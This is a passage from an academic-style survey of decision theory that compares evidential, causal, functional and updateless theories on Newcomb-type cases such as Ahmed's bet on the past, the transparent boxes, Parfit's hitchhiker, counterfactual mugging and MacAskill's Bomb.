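MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about where the dependence begins. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers there, they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators' physical properties do not determine which algorithm the foreign one runs. If he is right, whether the simulator ran the player's algorithm depends on how we choose to read its output, and FDT would recommend taking one box on one reading and both on another.

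A loose standard for what counts as the same algorithm creates the opposite problem. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs every algorithm that its states can be mapped onto, so a great many processes run a great many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match the player's decision function, and she would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output. MacAskill concludes that, without an account of these hypotheticals, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note."

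A defender of FDT has recently proposed doing without a general account of sameness. On this proposal, two processes are equivalent if we can turn one into the other by relabelling inputs and outputs. The calculators are equivalent because adding or removing a minus sign converts each display into the other. The relabelling may ignore detail, so that every way of picking up both boxes counts as one output, and it need not cover every situation. A relabelling matters to a decision only if the agent can find it, check it and gain by acting on it. Otherwise she follows CDT. This excludes the economy, because nobody has suggested how an agent could exploit a match with it.

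This version of FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on nationality, usually both if the predictor is a shrewd human judge, and one box if the predictor simulates the agent. An agent clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation should plan to take one box there and both boxes in reality. The advice changes twice as the predictor and the agent become more capable, which the proposal's author considers correct.

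Relabelling alone is not enough, however, because a light switch has two positions that could be matched to the player's two possible answers. We rule out the switch by also requiring evidence that the other process would have answered differently if the player had. For the simulator, we can get this evidence by putting many different questions to the player and the computer and checking whether their answers keep matching. The statistician, who knows only the player's nationality, would quickly fail this test. The test gives an agent a practical way to recognise many cases, but it still relies on a judgement about what would have happened if her function had a different output.

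Another reply is that we need facts about computation for other purposes, such as deciding whether a simulated person can suffer. If no fact settles which algorithm a computer runs, a functionalist cannot say whether it contains a conscious copy of the player. Neal's reason for taking one box depends on there being such a copy, so causal theorists who accept that reason share part of FDT's difficulty. They avoid this difficulty when they take both boxes from the statistician.

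### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to draw these differences. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the decision, the forecast and the winnings. A mechanised graph adds a mechanism variable for each, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. Arrows run from this rule to her decision and to the forecast's mechanism, and from that mechanism to the forecast. The decision and the forecast both have arrows to the winnings.

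With D for the decision, R for the rule and V for the agent's utility, the theories calculate different quantities on the same graph:

- EDT uses E(V | D = one box). Learning that she takes one box is evidence about her rule, and so about the forecast and the money.
- CDT uses E(V | do(D = one box)). Setting the decision from outside cuts the arrow from the rule, so the forecast does not change.
- FDT uses E(V | do(R = "take one box")). Setting the rule changes the decision and the forecast together.

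We can represent the statistician with a graph that MacDermott and colleagues use for the causal theorist's view of the twins, in which shared source code is a common cause of both players' rules. Here nationality replaces the code, with one arrow to the player's rule, another to the forecast, and none between the rule and the forecast. Conditioning on taking one box still makes the million probable, because that choice is evidence of her nationality's habits. Setting the rule doesn't change the forecast, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. The two graphs can have identical probabilities for decisions and forecasts, and the theories' disagreements come from which arrows exist and which variable each theory sets.

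Some of FDT's distinctive choices don't require logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of CDT, which sets the player's rule instead of her decision but considers only physical causes. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the player's rule physically influences the predictor who examined her. On the borrowed graph, it takes both boxes when the predictor is the statistician. It differs from FDT in the twins case, because changing one player's compiled rule has no physical effect on the other's.

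An arrow in such a graph can also represent a weak dependence, which helps with the case of the judge of character. Suppose his impression depends mostly on the player's manner, so that changing her rule to one-boxing without changing her manner would raise the probability of the million by only 5 percentage points. The change would then be worth $50,000, less the $1,000 she leaves behind. The two options tie when the effect is a tenth of a percentage point. If the complicated process S acquires its dependence on her rule gradually, the advice switches where the two values are equal, and MacAskill's jump in value disappears. The graph shows that a theory could represent logical dependence that comes in degrees, but not that logical dependence does come in degrees.

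Representing Neal's simulated player takes more than one such graph. Each graph describes the world from one agent's standpoint and gives her decision a fixed place. A player who may be the simulation doesn't know whether her decision is upstream of the forecast or beside it, so she has to weigh two graphs by her credence in each, as in the table of credences above.

The graphs also suggest how to tell which predictor one faces, at least where the dependence is physical. An experimenter can get the information CDT requires by assigning acts at random, provided that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. For the updateless version, she assigns decision rules instead. Suppose she trains randomly chosen players to take one box before any predictor examines them. Only the simulator's forecasts, not the statistician's, would change with the training. MacDermott and colleagues know of no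 comparable experiment for logical dependence.

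## A bet on the past that your own choice settles

A two-boxer who faces a fallible predictor may still get lucky and find the million. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a bet that rules out such luck. The bet requires only an agent who believes in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. It involves no predictor, gene or copy.

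Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now. She is certain that determinism is true, believes what Billy tells her and cares only about the money. She also thinks she is free to take either bet, so it makes sense for her to ask which one she should take.

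Bet 1 dominates because it is $9 better in each column. If p is Suzie's credence in P, the causal expected utilities are 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 for Bet 1 and p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 for Bet 2, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, and recommends Bet 2. Suzie can work all this out before she chooses.

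Two simpler choices show the conflict. In one, a fair coin replaces P, and in the other, Suzie chooses between losing a dollar and gaining one. The values below are for Bet 1 and Bet 2, or for losing and gaining the dollar. They assume that Suzie thinks she is equally likely to choose either option.

| | Evidential mapping | Causal mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a fair coin | 4.5 and −4.5 | 4.5 and −4.5 |
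| Bets on P | −1 and 1 | 4.5 and −4.5 |
| Lose $1 or gain $1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

On the causal reading, the mapping thesis requires Suzie to treat P like the coin. This is harder to accept than two-boxing, because Billy isn't rewarding irrational choices and Suzie has no chance of winning the $10. The twins' decision table also includes outcomes that cannot occur, but a second player's choice helps to determine what each twin wins. Given determinism, Suzie's act alone entails what she gets.

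A causal theorist can still use the defence from unequal opportunities. On this defence, everyone who takes Bet 1 could only have lost $1 or $10, and chose the smaller loss, while everyone who takes Bet 2 passed up $10. But nobody could have won that $10 unless the past or the laws had been different.

### Small miracles

Suppose Suzie takes Bet 2 and wins $1. To find out what would have happened if she had taken Bet 1, Lewis keeps history as it was until shortly before her choice. He then supposes a "small miracle", a minor breach of the actual laws, such as a neuron firing when it otherwise would not have, which leads her to take Bet 1.

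Ahmed words P so that it stays true in this imagined world. P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, guarantees under the actual laws that Suzie takes Bet 2. A miracle just before the bet changes neither that ancient state nor what it guarantees under the actual laws. So on Lewis's account, Suzie would have won $10.

Some causal theorists may accept this and take Bet 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues similarly that, in Newcomb's problem with a prediction that is certain to be accurate, someone who takes one box would still have done better by taking both. In Suzie's case, however, "would have done better" means "would have done better if a law of nature had failed", and she is certain that none will.

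### A bet on the laws

Lewis's method holds the past fixed and lets the laws differ. Ahmed's book pairs the bet on the past with a bet on the laws that exploits this. A scientist is almost certain of L, a system of deterministic laws. She must affirm or deny L and cares only about telling the truth, so a true statement has utility 1 and a false one has utility 0. She should obviously affirm L, but CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals never ranks affirming L above denying it.

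Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, explain why. Suppose that the scientist would speak truly if she affirmed L. There are two possibilities:

- She does affirm L, so L is true. If she had denied it, a miracle would have made L false, and her denial would have been true.
- She denies L. In the nearest world where she affirms it, L is true and the past is the same as in ours. L cannot lead from the same past to two different acts, so L must be false in our world, and her denial is true.

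In both cases she would also speak truly by denying L, so she is at least as confident that denying it would be truthful as that affirming it would be. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in L and equally likely to affirm or deny it whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it would still have been false had she acted otherwise. On the causal mapping, affirming L scores 0.495 and denying it 0.505. On the evidential mapping, the scores are 0.99 and 0.01.

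Goodman and Dorr hold the laws fixed instead. On their view, if Suzie had acted otherwise, the past would have been slightly different all the way back. So P would have been false if she had taken Bet 1 and true if she had taken Bet 2. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that a counterfactual version of CDT can use this account to reach Ahmed's verdicts.

But the argument about L also works against this account. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who is convinced of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in some state H. If acting otherwise would have required a different past, CDT permits her to deny H.

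The underlying problem, as Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, is that the agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they entail what she will do. She therefore cannot consistently hold both fixed while she varies her act.

Following the philosopher Daniel Nolan, Williamson and Sandgren propose that counterfactuals can be about impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but the agent does something else. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also defends an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if the agent had acted differently. If impossible worlds are allowed, the first scientist would speak truly by affirming L exactly when L is true, so affirming it scores 0.99. This doesn't help Suzie, because P is now fixed however she chooses,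 and Bet 1 is still better by $9 whether P is true or false.

### Whether Suzie has a decision to make

Howard Sobel and James Joyce reply that cases like Suzie's are not real decisions, so CDT cannot give bad advice about them. Joyce doesn't think determinism rules out decisions in general. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave both acts open. But Suzie's winnings depend on whether P is true, and specifying that leaves only one act possible. In Joyce's view, she is then trying to discover what she will do, not deciding what to do.

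Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that Suzie doesn't know which act is determined, so she can deliberate about both, as believers in determinism do every day. It is unclear why having money on the question should take this ability away. They add a case that Joyce cannot dismiss as easily. An agent has three options, and each possible state of the world excludes one of them:

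| | State 1 (excludes A) | State 2 (excludes B) | State 3 (excludes C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Two options remain open in every state, so she has a choice even by Joyce's standard. If she is confident enough of state 1, CDT recommends A because of the $100. But she can choose A only if state 1 does not hold, and then A pays nothing.

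Kment objects to Joyce's advice for agents who are unsure whether determinism is true. Joyce thinks that such an agent should assess her options on the assumption that her choice is not determined, because otherwise she has no real choice. Suppose she is nearly certain of determinism. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, she should bet against determinism, because that bet pays $1 rather than nothing if determinism is false.

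### Leaving out what the laws exclude

Sandgren and Williamson's own solution, Selective Causal Decision Theory, keeps Lewis's formula but first removes any outcome the agent is certain would break a law. If D is the proposition that one of the dependency hypotheses that exclude act A is true, then

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K | not D) · U(A and K)

In the case with three options, A scores 0, and B and C score 10 each. For Suzie, the theory removes the $10 prize and the $10 loss, leaving −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, even an agent who is certain of determinism does not know that any particular cell would break a law, so the theory removes nothing and recommends taking both boxes.

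Ahmed argues that no theory of this kind is really causal, because causal theorists have to consider what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, even in worlds that are certainly not actual. Sandgren and Williamson answer that they ignore outcomes the laws exclude because trying to bring them about is futile, not because the act is bad news. Causal reasoning then applies to the outcomes that remain.

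They leave open how certain the agent must be. If Suzie is only 99 per cent confident that P would determine her to take Bet 2, and equally confident that its falsity would determine her to take Bet 1, a strict version of the theory removes no outcomes and recommends Bet 1. A version that ignores outcomes once her confidence passes some threshold can recommend Bet 2, but a tiny change in her confidence can reverse that recommendation.

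Kment presents a harder case for the theory. P is now the proposition that the past and the laws determine that Suzie lowers her hand. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 40 per cent chance of landing heads, and the result is independent of what she does. If she raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising her hand therefore wins only if the coin landed heads, with probability 0.4, while lowering it wins if the coin landed tails, with probability 0.6.

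But if she is evenly split, the causal mapping gives a 0.7 probability of winning if she raises her hand and 0.3 if she lowers it. Winning and losing are both lawfully possible with either act, so, according to Kment, the selective theory removes no outcomes and agrees with CDT. He thinks this answer is wrong, because P cannot help her win by raising her hand.

### Kment's rule

Kment instead thinks an agent should use her causal beliefs to identify which facts her decision does not affect, and then ask which option is best given those facts. These facts include the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the whole past.

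Kment replaces the friend who can see into the boxes with an adviser who knows every fact that the choice doesn't affect. If these facts leave both options possible, the adviser can work out what each would yield. Under determinism, they leave only one option possible, and she could evaluate the other only by ignoring something she knows. She therefore has no basis for telling Suzie that the other bet would have paid more.

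The agent does not know all the unaffected facts, so she has to average over the possibilities. Let b be a complete description of what those facts might be, and let ◇A be the proposition that they leave A possible. Kment's rule is

EU(A) = Σ Cr(b | ◇A) · U(A and b)

To evaluate Bet 1, Suzie supposes that the past and the laws allow her to take it. Since she is certain of determinism, P must then be false, and Bet 1 is worth −1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth 1. In the coin case, the rule gives 0.4 for raising her hand and 0.6 for lowering it.

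Kment proves that this is equivalent to a weighted average of EDT and CDT:

EU(A) = w · (evidential value) + (1 − w) · (causal value)

The weight w is the agent's credence, given ◇A, that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A. She calculates the evidential value assuming that they do, and the causal value assuming that they do not.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule recommends taking both boxes only if the player is almost certain that her choice is not determined. Suppose the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and the player considers each choice equally likely, whether or not determinism is true.

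| Credence that the choice is determined | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 per cent | 502,010 | 498,990 |
| 50 per cent | 633,333 | 367,667 |
| 100 per cent | 900,000 | 101,000 |

One-boxing becomes the better choice once credence in determinism passes about 0.25 per cent, so anyone who takes determinism even slightly seriously should take one box. A convinced determinist should follow EDT in every problem and refuse the charity's $1,000 unless the tickle defence applies to her.

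Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that this kind of concession is unavoidable for any theory that evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging the utilities of what might follow. He argues that an agent who follows such a theory cannot both bet sensibly on deterministic laws and take both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those laws. Kment's theory belongs to this class, and he gives up the demand to take both boxes in such a problem. He therefore also rejects the usual dominance principle and would apply dominance only when the probabilities of the states stay the same on the supposition that each option is possible.

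His rule can also lead an agent to bet against her own beliefs about the laws. Suppose the scientist has these credences:

- 0.6 that L is true and determines, with the past, that she will deny it;
- 0.1 that L is true and determines, with the past, that she will affirm it;
- 0.3 that L is false and her choice is undetermined, with a one-in-seven chance that she will affirm L.

To evaluate affirming L, she ignores the first possibility, so the probability that L is true becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. To evaluate denying L, she ignores the second, so the probability that L is false becomes 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. She should therefore deny L, although she is 70 per cent confident that it is true. EDT recommends affirming L, because her choice is no evidence about whether L is true.

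Kment finds this verdict plausible on reflection, because affirming L is impossible in most cases where L is true. But he objected to CDT partly because it implies that people should deny laws they have good reason to believe.

The rule also treats an act that is determined very differently from one that is almost determined. Suppose the Newcomb player is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her options a chance of 0.9999. Both options are still possible, so the rule agrees with CDT. If she becomes certain that those facts determine her choice, the value of one-boxing jumps from 500,000 to 900,000. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because supposing that an option is possible gives her no information about the box in the first case and a great deal in the second. This explains why his formula produces the jump, but someone who finds the jump implausible can take it as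 a reason to reject the formula.

The two Newcomb players in this comparison have the same evidential mapping and the same causal mapping, but Kment gives them different advice. His account therefore violates the mapping thesis on each reading. It also violates the weaker version, which someone who averages evidential and causal values with fixed weights would satisfy, because neither mapping specifies whether the choice is determined. His account satisfies the thesis only for a further mapping, which assigns each act the lottery that results from holding the unaffected facts fixed, on the supposition that they leave the act possible.

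Selective Causal Decision Theory also violates the causal reading of the thesis, because it recommends Bet 2 to Suzie but Bet 1 to someone betting on a fair coin. To keep that reading, a causal theorist must recommend Bet 1 to Suzie, deny that she has a decision to make, or find an account of causal influence in which her choice influences P.

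## Boxes you can see into, the hitchhiker and the bomb

In most of the cases so far, the agent chooses before she learns whether the prediction, the gene or the past is in her favour. If she finds out first, her credences change, and her evidential and causal mappings change with them. The mapping thesis concerns the outcomes of each act according to the agent's beliefs, so we have to decide whether those are the beliefs she has when she chooses or the ones she had before she found out.

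Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees the million before deciding whether to take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game with two transparent boxes and credit it to Gary Drescher. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full.

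An agent who sees the million knows she will get $1,001,000 if she also takes the $1,000 and $1,000,000 if she leaves it. Her choice can't be evidence about a box she can see into, so the evidential and causal mappings are the same. Under both EDT and CDT, she should take the extra money.

But most people who see the million leave the $1,000. Suppose half of people would leave the $1,000 and half would take it, and the predictor is right about 90 per cent of each group. Then nine in ten people who see the million leave the $1,000. Evidential theorists, like causal theorists, now usually find an empty box, so they can no longer object that causal theorists end up poorer.

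### Choosing a plan before looking

An agent who thinks about the transparent boxes beforehand can choose among four plans.

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $900,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $100,100 |

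These averages come from the policy mapping. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to find the best plan by the credences she had before observing anything, and then to do what the plan says. The value of a plan π is

EU(π) = Σ P(O | π) · U(O)

where P(O | π) is her prior probability of outcome O if she follows π. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even while she is looking at the million.

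The phrase "if she follows π" can still have an evidential, causal or logical reading. A causal theorist who could bind herself to a plan before the prediction would choose the first row. If she planned after the prediction but before looking, she would choose the third row.

An agent can choose by her prior credences and still respond to evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He objects that a theory that uses prior credences would have her order avocado. Abram Demski replied that the plan "order whichever I turn out to like" has the highest expected utility by the prior, so she should order hummus.

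FDT also leaves the $1,000. For an agent who sees a full box, CDT and FDT compare these quantities for each act a:

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = full)

FDT: E(V | do(F(full) = a))

Here F(full) is the output of her decision function when its input is a full box. CDT holds fixed that the box is full, whereas FDT uses the observation only to select which output to vary. If F(full) were "take", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty, so she compares an expected 101,000 if the output is "take" with 900,100 if it is not.

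An agent who varies one output at a time can miss the best plan. Suppose she sees the result of a coin toss and then presses one of three buttons. Button C pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if a reliable predictor expects she would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press C after tails, A and B are worth nothing after heads, so she presses C. The same reasoning applies after tails. An agent who compares whole plans sees that always pressing A is worth $4. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies, though the simpler version is enough for their examples.

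They also use the value of information to argue for leaving the $1,000. Suppose the agent may wear a blindfold, and the predictor takes the blindfold into account. An evidential theorist who wears it takes one box and expects $900,000. Without it, she expects $101,000, because she would take the $1,000 whatever she saw. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 for the blindfold, much as Wells's evidential theorist pays to avoid looking at the light. An updateless agent has no such reason to avoid information, since she can plan to act the same way whatever she sees.

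### A ride out of the desert

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops. Taking her to town would cost the driver $20, and she could pay $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cares only about money, so the trip is worthwhile if the chance of payment is above 20 per cent. The driver can't make her pay, but is very good at detecting lies.

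Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so under both EDT and CDT she should keep the money. If she knows in the desert that she will keep it, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Suppose her death is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver is right 99 per cent of the time about whether she would pay. Then planning to pay has an expected cost of $10,099, and planning to refuse has one of $990,000.

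Yudkowsky and Soares raise the payment to $1,000 and claim that paying the driver is then equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind when you can see the million. We can check this by adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs, which doesn't change how they compare.

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Payoff plus $1,001,000 | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In town, pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | Full, leaves the $1,000 |
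| In town, keeps the money | $0 | $1,001,000 | Full, takes the $1,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | Empty, takes the $1,000 |

If the predictions are equally accurate, the two problems map acts to outcomes in the same way, both before and after the agent learns what was predicted. Someone who would pay the driver but take the extra $1,000 from the boxes must therefore either reject the mapping thesis at both times or care about something other than these payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people are responding to the vivid image of dying in the desert, or to the thought of betraying a rescuer.

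Betraying the driver may itself count as part of the outcome. If breaking her word would trouble the hitchhiker more than losing $1,000, paying is rational under CDT, and the driver can see that she will pay. Schwarz recommends designing successful agents by changing what they care about instead of their decision theory. For example, a proud person who follows CDT and would rather be ruined than submit will refuse a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. An aversion to betrayal could explain why paying the driver seems right, but it doesn't help a hitchhiker who cares only about her life and her money.

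### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Every hitchhiker who pays has received a ride, but in a problem called counterfactual mugging, the people who pay get nothing. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it forecasts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

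Under both EDT and CDT, she should refuse, because she will lose $100 if she pays and nothing if she doesn't. Before the toss, the plan to pay was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, and the plan to refuse was worth nothing. Under UDT, she should therefore pay. If the predictor is sometimes wrong, planning to pay is still better as long as its accuracy is above 50.5 per cent.

Two ordinary offers show how much depends on when we evaluate her choice. In the first, she bets on a coin that nobody has tossed yet, losing $100 on tails and winning $10,000 on heads. In the second, a stranger asks her for $100 if a coin lands tails and never gives her anything in return.

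| | Lottery for the plan to say yes | Result of saying yes, once asked |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a future toss | Even chance of −$100 or $10,000 | Even chance of −$100 or $10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Even chance of −$100 or $10,000 | −$100 |
| Stranger who asks after tails | Even chance of −$100 or $0 | −$100 |

Saying no is worth nothing in each case. The mugging has the same mapping from policies to outcomes as the bet, so UDT recommends saying yes to both. Once she has been asked, the mugging has the same mapping from acts to outcomes as the stranger's request, so EDT and CDT recommend saying no to both. UDT therefore satisfies the mapping thesis for plans but violates it for acts chosen after the observation, while EDT and CDT satisfy it for those acts but violate it for plans.

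UDT needs a prior, and real people may not have one that determines whether to pay. An agent who first hears of the predictor after the coin has landed has to use the credences she had before she knew she would meet it. If she thought she was equally likely to meet the predictor or somebody who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse such a request, planning to refuse is worth $5,000 on average and planning to pay only $2,475. She can't work out from the mugger's request which earlier possibilities to include.

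### The termite letter

UDT does not always recommend giving up money. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a homeowner has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor, who knows the truth, sends her a letter if exactly one of these is true:

- She has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
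- She has termites and will not pay.

She knows all this from the letter. Suppose the predictor is infallible and she thought there was a 10 per cent chance of termites before the letter came. Given that she has received it, if she pays, she has no termites, and if she refuses, she has them. Under EDT, paying has a value of −1,000 and refusing has a value of −1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't remove any termites.

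A plan to pay costs $100,900 on average, because she still has termites 10 per cent of the time and pays $1,000 the other 90 per cent. A plan to refuse costs $100,000. UDT and FDT therefore agree with CDT that she should refuse, and so would an evidential theorist who chose a plan before the letter came. The tickle defence does not help the evidential theorist after the letter arrives, because her choice would still be evidence about the termites even if she knew all her motives.

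### The bomb

MacAskill uses a case called Bomb to argue that FDT can give disastrous advice. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, the predictor left that box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, the predictor forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her choices again.

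Under EDT and CDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb.

To compare the plans, let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. A plan to take Left even on seeing a bomb costs her D once in 10^24 cases and nothing in the rest. A plan to take Right on seeing a bomb costs $100 in almost every case. Taking Left is the better plan if

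D × 10^−24 < 100

which is true if D is less than $10^26. If D is $10 million, the plan to take Left has an expected cost of a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar. Even with a predictor who erred once in 100,000 cases, the two plans would be about equally good. Someone could still reject Left beforehand by refusing to trade any risk of such a death for money, but people who cross a road to save $100 accept a greater risk.

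### Whether a known payoff settles the choice

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain about the state of the world and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it. The principle follows from the mapping thesis if we use the beliefs the agent has when she chooses, because Bomb then has the same mapping as a plain choice between burning to death and losing $100.

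By her earlier beliefs, Bomb is more like an offer to remove a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death for $100, which hardly anyone would accept. Demski defends this comparison in his replies to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that a decision problem should come with a predictable way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that procedure. People who would take Left almost never see a bomb. He says that complaining about the rare case is like a gambler complaining about a very favourable bet because he happened to lose.

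The analogy leaves out that the agent in Bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't take back his bet. She is more like a gambler who can walk away without paying after he sees the dice. Casinos would turn away anyone they expected to do this, so he has a good reason to become the sort of person who pays. A causal theorist can accept that and still think he should walk away once he has lost.

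MacAskill proposes an alternative in which we evaluate acts, character traits and rules separately, each by its expected consequences. Demski objects that these evaluations should agree, because the best way of deciding should lead to the best acts.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT on the grounds that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. Even if they do, that doesn't settle Bomb. If the agent takes Left while looking at a real bomb, the prediction was wrong, so the dependence has failed in the one case that can kill her.

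She also has to trust the story to an extraordinary degree. Suppose that before looking she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the story is false and Left contains a bomb whatever she would choose. The plan to take Left then carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it is better than the plan to take Right only if D is below about $100 million. If she had expected to take Left and then saw a bomb, a false story would be about 10^18 times as probable as an error by the predictor. An ordinary person who used UDT might therefore take Right. MacAskill can rule out this doubt by stipulation, but readers may find it hard to set the doubt aside when they consult their intuitions.

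The story also doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left to save $100, so the forecast would have been Left. A bomb could then be there only because of an error, and UDT would recommend taking Right, because her response to a visible bomb didn't affect the forecast.

If the simulation saw the bomb and the note, the agent can't be sure that she is not the simulation. Suppose she cares about the real person even if she is the simulation. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because her real counterpart would hardly ever see a bomb. Taking Left then saves the real person $100. If she expects to take Right, she is as likely to be real as simulated, and taking Left would have a 50% chance of killing her. CDT therefore supports whichever choice she expects to make.

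Someone who cares only about what happens to herself would take Right in either case. If she is the real person, taking Right saves her life, and if she is a simulation that ends as soon as it chooses, she loses nothing by it. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". Another commenter answers that even a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, but she can reply that she never did bind herself.

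### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz thinks that FDT asks agents to weigh options they don't have. Once someone faces a blackmailer's demand for $1, avoiding the blackmail "isn't on the table". A reader called dxu replied that the person in the story may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whose refusal prevents the blackmail. On this view, her decision determines whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer judges people by reputation, but less so if the blackmailer runs conscious simulations, since each simulated person would be just as sure of being real.

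His example Procreation is meant to show that FDT can make its followers worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values even a miserable existence. He thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy life is worth 10 to him, a miserable one 2 and never existing 0. Suppose also that there was a 90 per cent chance that his father would do whatever FDT recommended, and that otherwise his father would have had a child.

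Under CDT, the son doesn't have children, since his father's choice is in the past and a happy life is better than a miserable one. Under FDT, he compares two outputs of the function that he and his father share. If it returns "have children", he certainly exists and is miserable, which is worth 2. If it returns "don't", he has a 10 per cent chance of existing, with an expected value of 1, so he chooses to have children.

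One reader objected that the same reasoning applies to the father, the grandfather and so on, and that if their choices always match, no follower of FDT who declines to have children could exist. Schwarz replied that he meant the correlation to be imperfect, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

The result depends on whom we compare. Among men whose fathers followed FDT, CDT users are happy and FDT users are miserable. If sons always use their fathers' theory, few followers of CDT are born. This favours FDT only if we count people who never exist as having done badly.

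Schwarz suggests replacing the supposition "FDT recommends this act" with "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". The new supposition isn't a mathematical falsehood. Read causally, it gives the son no reason to have children, because his disposition did not influence his father. Like the updateless version of CDT, it works for a predictor who has examined the agent but not for a distant copy.

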